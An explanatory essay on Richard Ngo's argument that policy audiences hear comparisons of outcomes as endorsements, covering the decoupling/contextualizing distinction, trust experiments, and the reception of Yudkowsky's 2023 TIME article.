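# Richard Ngo's "Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms" and how to speak about AI risk in policy debates

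## The distinction between decoupling and contextualizing norms

*Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* is a short essay that the AI researcher Richard Ngo posted on 1 April 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Ngo claims that listeners in policy debates often take a value judgement, such as "outcome X is worse than outcome Y", as support for bringing Y about. He advises people who are used to judging each claim by itself to allow for this when they speak, especially in public.

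At the time, Ngo worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on AI governance and forecasting, according to *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022). He had come from the AI laboratory DeepMind. He left OpenAI in November 2024 and told colleagues that he found it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. He is now an independent researcher and studies how small agents combine into larger ones, according to *Richard Ngo*, his profile at the research training programme MATS.

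Ngo's essay relies on the terms "decoupling norms" and "contextualizing norms", which he took from Chris Leong. Leong had built on an analysis by the blogger John Nerst, who took the word "decoupling" from cognitive psychology. Its meaning changed along the way, and some later disputes about the distinction stem from that change.

### From a mental ability to a rule of debate

The psychologist Keith Stanovich uses "cognitive decoupling" to describe how an individual considers a hypothetical by building a temporary model of the world and keeping it separate from their beliefs about the actual world. *Defining features versus incidental correlates of Type 1 and Type 2 processing*, by Stanovich and Toplak, treats the ability to maintain that separation as the key feature of the kind of thinking that hypothetical reasoning requires.

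Lucy Keer's *Cognitive decoupling and banana phones* (2019) traces the term "decoupling" to a 1987 paper by the psychologist Alan Leslie on how small children pretend. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone still knows that it is a banana. Leslie proposed that the child makes a mental copy of "this is a banana" and alters only the copy.

Stanovich tried to use the same idea to explain why some adults reason better than others. One of his examples is a syllogism: all living things need water; roses need water; therefore roses are living things. Most university students wrongly accept this as valid, but hardly anyone accepts an argument of the same form about insects, oxygen and mice, whose conclusion is that mice are insects. People already know that roses are alive, and that knowledge interferes with judging the inference. Someone who decouples well can set it aside. Keer doubts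 that Leslie's mechanism can explain these differences, because if toddlers can do it, it will not separate rational adults from irrational ones. She still thinks that people differ in how well they can separate an abstract structure from its context.

Another blogger, Sarah Constantin, then speculated that there might be a "cognitive decoupling elite", people with some mathematical training who are comfortable with abstract, devil's-advocate argument. Falkovich (2018) quotes her in *The context is conflict* and includes her caveat that she expected this group to be as prone to dogmatism as anybody else, which he thinks people too often leave out. By this point, "decoupling" described a type of person as well as a mental operation.

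Nerst applied the distinction to a public quarrel between the podcaster Sam Harris and Ezra Klein, who had founded the news site Vox. In April 2017 Harris had interviewed Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a book on intelligence whose chapter on average IQ differences between racial groups had been controversial for over two decades. Vox responded with a piece by three academics. According to Vox's *The Sam Harris Debate* (2018), they argued that Harris and Murray had the science and its implications very wrong. In April 2018 Harris and Klein debated it for about two hours on a podcast, which Harris published as *Identity & Honesty* (2018).

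It was hard to say what Harris and Klein disagreed about because, as Quillette (2018) pointed out, neither would commit himself on the genetics, neither wanted Murray silenced, and neither backed Murray's social policies. Nerst argued that they disagreed about what sort of conversation they were having, which Harris took to be about science and Klein took to be about politics. Klein had complained, in a passage that Falkovich reproduces, that in more than two hours Harris and Murray never seemed to mention slavery or segregation. Klein saw that silence as part of what the two men had communicated. Harris thought the history had no bearing on whether a finding was true, and he attributed Klein's insistence on it to tribal loyalty.

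Nerst's account of Harris's side turns the ability to decouple into a norm. To separate an idea from its implications, he wrote, a high-decoupler need only announce it ("by X I don't mean Y"), and from then on "you have the right to have your claims evaluated in isolation", as Keer quotes him. Other people have to respect a right, and nothing in Stanovich's work on reasoning implies one. Nerst treated decoupling as both an ability and a norm in a single sentence, in which scientists and analytic philosophers have a knack for it and "learn to take this norm for granted". The ethicist Rebecca Brown noticed the same ambiguity. She writes in *Decoupling, Contextualising and Rationality* that Nerst first called decoupling a "skill" that low-decouplers lack and revised this in a later post. He had good reason to revise it, because calling decoupling a skill implies that a listener who brings up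 the implications has failed at something, when she may simply be declining to follow a norm that she never accepted.

### Leong's two definitions

Leong completed the change in May 2018 with a LessWrong post, *Decoupling vs Contextualizing Norms*, which described two sets of expectations instead of discussing ability. Ngo quotes both definitions. Under decoupling norms, it is "eminently reasonable to require the truth of your claims to be considered in isolation", without regard to what they might imply. If a listener keeps raising implications after the speaker has asked to leave them out, people often see this as sloppy thinking or an attempt to deflect. Under contextualizing norms, it is "eminently reasonable to expect certain contextual factors or implications to be addressed", and a speaker who doesn't address them looks careless or evasive.

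Each definition has two parts, an entitlement and a penalty. The penalties explain why arguments between decouplers and contextualizers turn bitter so fast, because each side commits what the other regards as an offence by following its own rules. In a line that Leong uses as an epigraph, Nerst writes that when a decoupler sets implications aside, it looks to a contextualizer like "a lack of empathy for those threatened", and when a contextualizer refuses to allow this, it looks to a decoupler like "naked bias".

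Leong's example was an invented statistic that people with blue eyes are twice as likely as everyone else to commit murder. If one in 100,000 people without blue eyes committed murder in a given year, then two in 100,000 people with blue eyes would, and the other 99,998 would not.

A decoupler hears a claim about two rates, which can be checked against the figures. To a decoupler, it is churlish, in Leong's word, to object as though the speaker had called blue-eyed people dangerous or said that anyone should treat them differently. A contextualizer accepts the arithmetic but also considers the audience. Few listeners will work out the 99,998, many will come away associating blue eyes with murder, and blue-eyed people will bear the consequences. The contextualizer therefore thinks the speaker should at least add that nobody ought to regard blue-eyed people as likely criminals. The two disagree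 about whether a speaker is responsible for the conclusions an audience is likely to draw.

Leong has since rewritten the post. In the new version the murderers are people born in even-numbered years, and each side makes its case in its own voice. The decoupler now complains that compulsory disclaimers amount to soft censorship, and the contextualizer replies that a disclaimer is easy to give and involves saying nothing untrue. (The new statistic does not quite work. Leong now compares the group with the general population, and since about half of all people are born in even years, a rate twice the general one would leave no murders for the other half.)

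The definitions changed too. Decoupling norms now give people "a right to expect" that others will judge their claims on the merits, and contextualizing norms concern what a responsible person weighs when deciding "what kinds of statements are acceptable". The older wording only required speakers to address certain implications, but under the newer one there may be some statements they should not make at all. Ngo's argument depends only on the older, milder requirement. He says that most of the statements in question "are not impossible to say" in a policy debate but take more care.

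### Ranking outcomes, permitting acts, and implying things

Ngo names LessWrong and philosophers' discussions of axiology as two settings with strong decoupling norms. Axiology is the part of ethics that ranks outcomes as better or worse, without saying what anyone may do. For example, someone kept awake by a neighbour's party can make the axiological judgement that it would be better if the music stopped at midnight than at three. That judgement leaves open whether he may cut the neighbour's power.

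A person can consistently say that Y is better than X and still refuse to bring Y about if they accept deontological constraints, which are rules against kinds of acts that hold even when the act would lead to a better outcome. For example, even if a teacher is certain, and correct, that a pupil would be happier at another school, it would be wrong for her to forge the parents' signature on the transfer form.

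The philosopher H. P. Grice gave the standard account of when listeners will understand a speaker that way. A conversational implicature is what a speaker conveys beyond the literal sentence, because listeners assume that the remark is relevant and sufficiently informative. Davis (2019), in *Relevance Norms; Or, Gricean Implicature Queers the Decoupling/Contextualizing Binary*, gives the example "I ate some of the cookies". The sentence is true even if the speaker ate every one. But "all" would have been more informative and just as easy to say, so a listener who assumes the speaker is cooperative concludes that some cookies are left. The speaker can cancel the implicature by adding "in fact, I ate them all". Nerst's "by X I don't mean Y" cancels an implicature in the same way.

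### Davis's objection

Zack Davis drew on Grice to argue that Leong's distinction is a false dichotomy, because everyone expects speakers to take some context into account. If a host tells a guest that the washing machine is by the stairs, knowing that it is broken, the statement is true, but even people who favor decoupling wouldn't defend him. According to Davis, people disagree about which context is relevant, and he proposed the term "relevance norms" instead.

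Davis tested this by putting Leong's statistic into two conversations. In the first, Della tells her aunt Judith about her coming third date with a man who has beautiful blue eyes, and Judith warns her that blue-eyed people commit murders at twice the general rate. Davis thinks that Judith is plainly wrong to say this, whichever set of norms one prefers. Della already knows a good deal about the man from two dates, and Davis roughly guesses that his eye colour raises her risk from one in a million to one in 500,000. Judith is being uncooperative, as the host was, because she has frightened Della over almost nothing. In the second conversation, someone asks a documentary maker who films murderers in prison why so many of the interviewees have blue eyes. Here the same sentence is the obvious answer, and it is hard to see how he could reply without it.

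Davis also worried that once a group accepts Leong's term "contextualizing norms" as legitimate, anyone who dislikes a discussion could derail it by endlessly demanding disclaimers. In a comment under Leong's post, he wrote that he had basically only seen the phrase used to stonewall. He was replying to a commenter who had found it useful for telling people what sort of conversation they were entering.

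The two conversations show that the sentence alone cannot settle whether an objection is fair, but they are a weaker answer to the worry that Leong's example was meant to illustrate. For Grice, a remark is relevant if it serves the purpose of the exchange, but stigma affects people outside the exchange. The documentary maker's answer is relevant to the question, yet if it is shown on television, it may still lead a million viewers to distrust people with blue eyes. Decouplers and contextualizers disagree about whether he should add a further sentence for those viewers, and a test of relevance does not settle that disagreement. Davis also admits that he has no account of what makes a fact relevant.

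Leong has acknowledged the objection without adopting it. The rewritten post recommends Davis's reply and fairly summarizes it as the view that people differ in what they count as relevant context, not in how much they contextualize. In a footnote, Leong concedes that the distinction is "more of a spectrum than a binary" but keeps the binary because it is easier to explain. This does not fully answer Davis, because a spectrum still runs from less context to more, and Davis thinks the amount is the wrong thing to measure. A reader of Leong's repost on the Effective Altruism Forum came closer to Davis's point, remarking that contextualizers are not one group because people with different political aims will miss different pieces of context.

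The distinction holds up better as a difference between settings than as a division of people into two camps, and Grice's terms can express it. Settings vary in which unstated conclusions listeners draw from a remark, and in whether listeners let the speaker cancel those conclusions. In a philosophy seminar, to take Brown's example, a speaker can say that killing random people and sharing out their organs might lengthen lives overall, add that nobody should do it, and expect the class to discuss the first point. Brown suspects that such moves "may only have local power", because in ordinary conversation listeners sensibly consider who is speaking, in what tone, and what the speaker leaves out. In another of her examples, a sentence approving of women who stay at home instead of taking paid work has a different meaning when a member of the Taliban says it than when a lifelong campaigner for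 women's rights does. Listeners who take the speaker into account when they interpret a remark will also do so when they interpret a disclaimer.

Ngo uses the terms in this surviving sense. He applies the norms to places and kinds of discussion, and he allows for degrees, so Davis's objection does little to weaken his argument. It only requires that policy audiences treat what the speaker wants people to do as relevant context.

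## How a comparison of outcomes is heard as a call to act

Ngo gives the example of the claim that, other things being equal, it is worse for a child to die in an accident than for someone to murder an old person. In a seminar on axiology, people would argue about whether this is true. One person might say that the child loses more years of life, and another that a murder is bad in a way that an accident isn't. According to *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*, nobody there would think the speaker wanted to kill old people to save children from accidents, because everyone would assume that other constraints applied.

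Ngo thinks that in public, listeners could take the same sentence as at least a partial endorsement of killing the old to save the young, unless the speaker adds qualifications. This is the endorsement reading, in which listeners hear "X is worse than Y" as a proposal to bring about Y. A milder case is easier to believe. If a health minister says that a child's death is worse than a pensioner's, many pensioners will worry that the government is about to close one of their hospital wards.

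### Why policy audiences draw the inference

Ngo gives four reasons why policy discussions have strong contextualizing norms, one bad and three good. The bad one is that people in politics avoid decoupled statements because critics can attack such statements more easily. This habit probably reinforces itself, because if careful politicians never make bare comparisons, a listener who hears one has some reason to think the speaker meant more than the comparison.

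The good reasons for contextualizing norms come from abuses that decoupling norms make easier. A speaker can build a stereotype entirely out of true statements by choosing untypical cases. For example, a campaigner might describe one burglary after another by asylum seekers and never mention how rare such burglaries are. A speaker can also control the agenda with hypotheticals. An interviewer who asks a minister whether she would torture a prisoner to find a bomb makes torture the subject and leaves her to justify herself. If anyone objects, he can say he was "just asking questions". Finally, a speaker can exploit media that leave out detail by drawing an opponent into a careful answer that is bound to be misreported.

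All three abuses require someone who wants to mislead or to win. Members of a seminar mostly trust one another not to commit them, so they can take sentences literally. Ngo offers no evidence for his claim about policy discussions beyond these reasons, but the reasons explain why contextualizing norms would be stronger where people expect manipulation.

Ngo focuses on the burden these norms place on speakers and doesn't try to settle whether the norms are good. Some speakers will decide that a statement isn't worth making if they have to word it so carefully. He regards this as a response to the effort communication takes, not as dishonesty, and points out that decouplers impose similar burdens. Among decouplers, an accusation of bad faith needs strong justification because their strongest taboo is on insinuations about the speaker, as he explains in a reply under the post.

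Ngo's argument is about listeners hearing an endorsement that the speaker did not intend. Listeners may also take a remark as a sign of which side the speaker is on, but Ngo says little about this and mentions "reputational/coalitional concerns" only to set them aside.

### Refusing to start a war that one thinks is the lesser evil

Suppose Y is a war. Ngo lists five reasons why someone might believe X is worse than the war and still refuse to start it.

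She might accept a deontological constraint against starting wars. She might fear that endorsing this war would make other wars more likely, including ones she opposes. Or she might be able to start it only because people trusted her not to, like a general whose government would never have appointed him if it had thought he would attack on his own initiative. Ngo calls this a decision-theoretic constraint, since she must keep to the policy that others relied on when they gave her the power, even after she has it. The remaining reasons apply when many people disagree with her about the facts or about what matters. Starting the war alone would then mean defecting in what Ngo calls an epistemic or a moral prisoner's dilemma.

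Ngo groups all five under "cooperative/deontological morality". Only the first is a flat rule against a kind of act. The appeals to trust and to disagreement are cooperative constraints. They give people reasons not to act on their own judgement alone, either because others trust them not to or because others hold different beliefs or values. The worry about other wars is partly a forecast, so it won't reassure a listener who doubts that forecast.

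The audience can't tell from a bare comparison which of these reasons the speaker accepts, if any. People who hear a stranger call war the lesser evil, for example, don't know what would stop her from supporting it. Ngo therefore thinks it is often reasonable, under contextualizing norms, to hear the comparison as an endorsement.

### The epistemic prisoner's dilemma

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The LessWrong user MBlume introduced the epistemic version in April 2009 in *The Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma*.

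Two doctors are treating an epidemic in a village. One is more than 99% sure that it is malaria, and the other is equally sure that it is bird flu. They must choose medicine in separate rooms before an authority they both trust completely tells them which disease it is. The malaria doctor can take 5,000 units of malaria medicine or 10,000 units of bird-flu medicine. The bird-flu doctor can take 5,000 units of bird-flu medicine or 10,000 units of malaria medicine. Whichever disease it is, the village gets 5,000 useful units if each doctor takes the drug he believes in, and 10,000 if each takes the drug he thinks is worthless. Both doctors want to save the same patients, but they lose half the useful medicine because they disagree about a fact.

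An invented example with simpler numbers has the same structure. Two towns on a river both want to prevent floods. The upper town believes that dredging will reduce flooding and that embankments will make it worse, and the lower town believes the reverse. The upper town can dredge, and the lower town can build embankments. Suppose that each project is worth +1 by the beliefs of the town that carries it out and −2 by the beliefs of the other. In each cell below, the first number is the result by the upper town's beliefs, and the second is the result by the lower town's.

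| | Lower town holds back | Lower town builds embankments |
|---|---|---|
| Upper town holds back | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
| Upper town dredges | +1, −2 | −1, −1 |

The upper town expects to gain by dredging whatever its neighbour does, since +1 is better than 0 and −1 is better than −2. The lower town reasons the same way about its embankments. If both act, each believes that the valley is at −1, when it would have been at 0 if both had held back. Neither has to change its mind about the river to see this, and the valley is worse off whichever town is right.

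In the moral version, the table stays the same, but the towns agree about the river and want different things. Perhaps one wants to protect houses and the other a fishery. The numbers then measure how much each town values a result, so no survey of the riverbed could end the dispute. A commenter under MBlume's post pointed out that doctors can compare symptoms and agree on tests, but "there are no tests for wants and desires". Someone replied that some factual disagreements also persist after people have shared all the information they can. Still, someone who acts alone on a factual belief can hope that the others will eventually thank him, as MBlume imagines the mistaken doctor doing once he learns the diagnosis, while someone who overrides other people's values can't expect that.

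People disagree about whether the dilemma gives anyone a reason to hold back. MBlume thinks the doctors should at least agree that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. LessWrong's short reference entry *Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the standard answer from game theory, that each doctor should defect unless he gives some weight to the other's belief or knows that their choices are correlated. Several of MBlume's commenters said they would take the 5,000 units, and one planned to talk his colleague into cooperating and then break the agreement.

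In Ngo's war example, then, the argument from disagreement is strongest when other governments or groups could also act on their own views and might hold back if she does. If only she can act, she faces no prisoner's dilemma and needs another reason to hold back, such as the trust that others placed in her.

### Rival explanations of the misreading

Ngo assumes that listeners could take a comparison literally and that convention leads them not to. A commenter under his post disagreed, writing that contextualizing norms are not a norm at all. In this commenter's view, most people can't reliably hold two statements and the relation between them in working memory. When they hear "X would imply Y", they lose the relation and think the speaker asserted both X and Y. Another commenter suspected that people can follow an implication when it makes sense to them and they care about it. This commenter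 thought that people often believe X is false, see no point in reasoning about an impossible world, and resist the sentence without being able to explain why.

Suppose a water company says, "If the reservoir fails, the town will have to ration water." A listener who misses the "if" reports that the reservoir is failing and rationing is coming. A listener who is sure the reservoir is sound calls the statement scaremongering. A listener who follows contextualizing norms asks why the company brought this up now, and decides that it wants to ration water.

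The company would have to answer each listener differently. The contextualizer needs to hear the missing sentence, "we are not proposing to ration water". That sentence would give the listener who has lost track of the relation more to follow, so for them the company would do better to slow down, use fewer parts or draw a diagram. Neither remedy will persuade the listener who trusts the reservoir until the company gives some evidence that the reservoir could fail.

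Both rival explanations, memory and disbelief in X, fit "X would imply Y" better than Ngo's "X is worse than Y". Someone who forgets how a comparison related X and Y still has no reason to think the speaker wants Y. Memory might instead explain why disclaimers fail, if people remember "war is better than X" and forget "but we must not start one". Disbelief in X can more directly lead people to hear the comparison as an endorsement of Y. Comparing extinction with war looks pointless to someone who thinks AI could never cause human extinction. Grice says listeners assume that remarks have a point, so this listener may conclude that the speaker has some other reason to talk favourably about war.

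Critics may sometimes have understood the speaker correctly. Another commenter thought that much of the anger at AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article, which many of Ngo's readers had in mind, came from disagreement over how far to go to slow AI down. People who object for that reason want arguments about the policy itself, and better wording will not satisfy them.

Psychologists have also found that people can object to the comparison itself. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports five experiments on "sacred values", which a community treats as too important to weigh against ordinary goods. In two of the experiments, participants considered trades that put a price on such values, and responded with moral outrage and "moral cleansing", meaning acts that reaffirm their values. In one of these two, the researchers asked political activists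 about routine purchases, such as houses or a gardener's services, and about illegal trades, such as buying human organs.

Two more experiments concerned statistics about race, similar to Leong's invented murder rate. Racial egalitarians were the least likely to use such statistics and the angriest at people who did. In the last experiment, Christian fundamentalists were the most likely to reject "what if" questions about Biblical stories, such as how Jesus would have turned out if Joseph had left Mary. They also engaged in moral cleansing after merely thinking about such possibilities. People can therefore refuse to consider an X on moral grounds as well as factual ones.

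Tetlock and his co-authors predicted that observers would grow angrier the longer they thought someone had considered trading away a sacred value, even if that person finally refused. If so, a disclaimer could fail even with a listener who believes that the speaker doesn't want Y, because he objects to the speaker weighing it up at all. This probably applies less to Ngo's examples, which have deaths on both sides of the comparison, than to an economist who puts a price on the lives that a regulation would save.

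### Experiments on trust

If Ngo is right, people infer what a speaker would do from how the speaker ranks outcomes. *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) reports the closest experiments, which tested whom people trust after hearing a moral judgement. Participants read about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless a man called Adam pushes a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. They then read one person's answer that Adam should push, because "it is better to save five lives rather than one", and another's that he should not, because "killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences".

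A group of 195 Americans rated the person who rejected the killing as more moral and more trustworthy than the one who endorsed it, by slightly more than one standard deviation on each measure. In the next study, 219 participants imagined playing a trust game, in which they could send money to a partner, the experimenter would multiply it, and the partner could return some or keep it all. They said they would send 63% of their stake to the person who rejected the killing and 40% to the one who endorsed it, and 80% preferred the person who rejected it as a partner. A third study used real money and showed each of 144 participants only one of the two people. Participants sent 59% to the person who rejected the killing and 40% to the one who endorsed it. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in a replication atlas, lists one replication, by Bostyn and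 Roets in 2017, which confirmed the main finding.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave a plausible explanation in a conversation with Crockett, published by Edge as *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*. He said that if he takes a consequentialist position, which judges acts by their results, other people learn that he might break a rule in his dealings with them in some circumstances. Ngo's listeners likewise don't know whether someone who calls war the lesser evil would break a rule.

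But the person whom participants distrusted said outright that Adam should push, so they did not have to infer an endorsement from a ranking of outcomes. To test Ngo's claim directly, researchers would add someone who says only that five deaths are worse than one, and ask participants what that person wants Adam to do. They would also vary the setting, since Ngo's claim is about the difference between a seminar and a policy debate. The answer that participants preferred is still encouraging for Ngo's advice, because it allows that killing might have good consequences and adds a constraint, which is roughly what he wants speakers to do.

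Another result suggests that people react to the act more than to the ranking. Everett and colleagues gave 740 participants either the footbridge case or a version in which Adam diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one worker. In both cases the choice is between five deaths and one. In the footbridge case, where Adam uses the stranger's body to stop the trolley, participants had less trust in the person who endorsed the killing than in the person who didn't. In the diversion case they trusted the two about equally, and 64% preferred to partner with the person who endorsed the killing.

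In a study of 292 people, participants judged someone who endorsed pushing the man as less immoral if he had called the decision very difficult. But they did not rate him as significantly more trustworthy or send him significantly more money. A speaker who says how terrible a choice is may therefore improve the audience's opinion of his morals without persuading them to rely on him.

Later work distinguished two parts of consequentialism: accepting harm to some people for the sake of others, and treating everyone's welfare as equally important. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) found a robust preference, across four studies with 2,086 participants, for people who don't accept such harm.

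In the study closest to policy, *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021), Everett, Colombatto and colleagues showed people in 22 countries statements by leaders about the COVID-19 pandemic. They collected the data in late 2020 and kept 23,929 participants after exclusions. Leaders who accepted harm for the greater good, for example by giving scarce ventilators to younger patients first, averaged 3.35 for trust on a seven-point scale, against 4.95 for leaders who refused. When participants chose between one leader of each kind to control a charitable donation, the estimated probability of choosing the one who accepted the harm was 21%, but one of the two planned analyses of the votes did not reach its significance threshold.

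The ratings reversed when the question was whether to share medicine or protective equipment with other countries. Leaders who wanted to send supplies wherever they would do the most good scored 4.51, and those who put their own citizens first scored 3.98. So participants did not distrust every leader who reasoned from outcomes.

In one statement that comes close to a bare comparison, a leader said that prolonged restrictions would have "a far worse effect on our overall well-being", and that preventing COVID deaths was not all that mattered. Here too, though, participants knew which policy the leader favoured. Because the trust questions concerned the leader's general trustworthiness and advice on other issues, the study shows how being heard as endorsing harm affects trust in a leader, but not how often people hear an endorsement that the leader never made.

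Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, challenged the idea that audiences generally prefer people who refuse to do harm. They analysed data from 930 North Americans who played trust games with supposed partners and saw each partner's answer to a dilemma about a gas leak in a military hospital. Participants who would sacrifice one soldier to save several patients gave partners who agreed about 2.7 more credits, out of ten, than partners who refused. Participants who rejected the sacrifice gave partners who endorsed it about 1.5 fewer credits than partners who refused. Since most participants favoured the sacrifice, partners who endorsed it received more credits overall. The main test used only variations of the gas leak dilemma, but the researchers found the same pattern in the footbridge case when they reanalysed a pilot study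 of 272 people.

If that holds for policy debates, being heard as endorsing Y will do a speaker little harm with listeners who would choose Y over X, but a good deal with those who would not. A speaker who tests a comparison on colleagues who share her view may therefore get no warning of how the public will react.

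## Choosing how to say it, with the 2023 TIME article as the example

On 29 March 2023, three days before Ngo posted his essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that governments should stop the training of the most powerful AI systems everywhere. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. An open letter published the same day asked AI laboratories to pause such training for at least six months, but he had refused to sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions.

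He proposed an indefinite worldwide moratorium with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI and track all sales of GPUs, the chips used for training. If a country outside the agreement built a large GPU cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and allies with nuclear weapons to declare themselves "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

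The next day a reporter raised the article at the daily White House press briefing. According to the transcript, he told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that an expert from MIRI had warned that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked if she would agree that this did not sound good, and people laughed. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked, and she answered that the government had a comprehensive process in place. The reporter didn't mention nuclear war, but Vice did in a report headlined *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*.

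Yudkowsky made things worse on Twitter when someone asked him how many people were "allowed to die to prevent AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people). He replied that enough people would have to survive to keep the species going and feed themselves, because humanity would then still have a chance of reaching the stars. A commenter who quoted the tweet under *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* added that Yudkowsky later deleted it because he worried that some people would take it as advocating a nuclear first strike. The question was about what is permissible, but he gave his view of which outcomes leave humanity a future, so anyone who assumes he was answering the question will think he was saying those deaths are permissible.

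He defended the article in two notes. In the first, on 30 March, he wrote that politics rests on force and that writers should admit it. He credited George Orwell with the point that vague euphemisms let brutal policies win support without anyone justifying the harm they do. He argued that someone who asks for an effective treaty should therefore say that it may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He thought critics who called his proposal "violence" were punishing him for being frank and ignoring the difference between lawful and unlawful force.

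On 31 March he denied having suggested nuclear strikes, and wrote that the taboo on using nuclear weapons first "continues to make sense to me". He had meant that the allies should bomb a dangerous datacenter even if the country that built it had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in response. He wanted governments to announce this well in advance, because he blamed both world wars on countries being unclear about what would make them fight.

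### What readers could fairly infer

Ngo doesn't mention the article, and it fits his pattern imperfectly, because Yudkowsky did more than rank outcomes. He was telling governments what to do, had just asked for airstrikes, and explicitly accepted some risk of nuclear war. Readers could conclude without contextualizing norms that he would let that risk rise to stop AI. But Vice drew several further conclusions.

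| Vice's wording | What Yudkowsky wrote in TIME | Was the inference warranted? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war is "preferable" to developing advanced AI | Preventing extinction by AI has priority over preventing nuclear war | Yes, as a ranking, since he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. The headline leaves out the extinction. |
| The world must be willing to destroy GPU clusters with airstrikes | Be willing to bomb a rogue datacenter outside the agreement | Mostly. Vice drops the limit to rogue datacenters. |
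| "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching" | Nothing about threatening to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Great powers "should not stop short of a full nuclear exchange" | Accept "some risk" of an exchange | No. A risk has become a plan. |
| He is "willing to kill potentially billions of people" | Accept some risk of a war that could kill that many | No. He accepts a risk of the deaths but doesn't propose to cause them. |

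The last two rows show the endorsement reading. Vice turned "preventing X matters more than preventing Y" into "be ready to bring about Y", even though it had quoted Yudkowsky's sentence in full a few paragraphs earlier.

Yudkowsky thought any plain reading ruled this out, but his own note suggests otherwise. When he repeated the phrase about running some risk of nuclear exchange, he added "initiated by the other country" in square brackets. Those five words, which distinguish his proposal from Vice's version of it, were not in the article. A commenter who defended him under Ngo's post said readers were supposed to interpret the sentence using what they already knew about deterrence and red lines. Another replied that neither appears in the sentence, so a sympathetic reader was adding context just as a hostile one did. That seems right, because someone who read the sentence by itself would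 learn only that Yudkowsky accepted some unspecified risk of nuclear war, not who would start it.

Vice's reporter also thought the danger imaginary, and contrasted this "fantasy problem" with real nuclear weapons. To a reader who agrees, accepting any risk of nuclear war to prevent extinction by AI looks pointless. In BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023), a columnist who took the danger seriously read the same article differently. The columnist thought nuclear and biological weapons were the obvious analogy, and that Yudkowsky was "almost certainly right" to doubt that countries could devise an international framework in six months.

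### Readers who understood him and disagreed

Some readers had no trouble with the wording. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that shared the article, praised Yudkowsky's honesty and consistency. The commenter thought the plan made sense if the chance of catastrophe was above 99%, as Yudkowsky seemed to believe, but put the chance below 20% and called the plan "absolutely insane" at that level. The commenter also thought bombing Chinese datacenters would be suicidal.

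That second belief matters as much as the first. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a nuclear war would kill half of humanity and that the moratorium would remove the danger from AI entirely. If enforcing it adds a 5% chance of war, the expected loss is 2.5% of the people now alive, which is much less than a 20% chance of losing everyone. If enforcing it makes war almost certain, the expected loss is about 50%, which is worse than a 20% chance of losing everyone but much better than a 99% chance. Two people who both put the danger from AI at 20% could therefore disagree completely about the treaty because they disagree about how China would respond, and Yudkowsky could not have settled that disagreement by phrasing his sentence better.

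Another commenter on Ngo's post agreed that nuclear devastation would be preferable if AGI meant certain extinction, but found that certainty "a bit scandalous". The commenter thought Yudkowsky should have worked out a detailed proposal with policy experts before making an emotional appeal to millions of lay readers.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that, as a matter of cooperation, people who know their estimate is an outlier among experts should be cautious about extreme action, even if they have already adjusted for the disagreement. The commenter added that recommending such action to governments is much less objectionable than taking it, because governments will hear from other experts too.

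### Stating the constraint in plainer words

For readers who did misunderstand, the obvious remedy was to state the missing constraint in the article itself. Yudkowsky stated it two days later on Twitter, where many TIME readers would never see it. His original sentence has 49 words. Here is a version with the constraint included:

> Make it explicit in international diplomacy that preventing human extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange. If a country outside the agreement builds a datacenter that could kill everyone, the allies will bomb it with conventional weapons, even if that country threatens nuclear retaliation. The allies will not use nuclear weapons first.

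This version has 57 words, eight more than the original. The first two sentences together are as long as the original, and the final eight-word sentence states the constraint.

A commenter defending Yudkowsky under Ngo's post had assumed that preventing misunderstandings would take much more work, and wrote that Yudkowsky would have had to embed a small lecture on international relations in the article. The commenter thought this would have helped in this case, but that doing it habitually would be "catastrophic", because nobody can work out how to make AI safe without discussing things too complicated to say that way. Someone replied that there were easy improvements, starting with the vague phrase "run some risk". This person thought most smart people who spent five minutes looking for the most likely misunderstandings would have picked out the sentences about nuclear exchanges, but conceded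 that outsiders can't see the sensible edits Yudkowsky did make.

The word count supports the second commenter, at least for this sentence. But "the allies will bomb it" is more alarming than the vaguer "willing to run some risk". Vice could still have reported, accurately, that an AI theorist would risk nuclear war to stop a datacenter. The rewrite only prevents the false claim that he wanted to start a nuclear war, and a reader who expects any such airstrike to end in one will hardly care about the difference.

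### Moving the point, or leaving it out

Another possibility is to make the point somewhere else. One commenter suggested working out difficult questions in places where people read carefully, and giving the public a much simpler summary. This suits questions such as how many deaths a policy could justify, which people can discuss for an hour in a seminar but not in a tweet. It suits the TIME sentence less well, because Yudkowsky wanted governments to adopt an extraordinary policy and thought the public had to understand why. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum put the magazine's print readership at 1.6 million. He could still have published the details elsewhere first, so that journalists had something to check.

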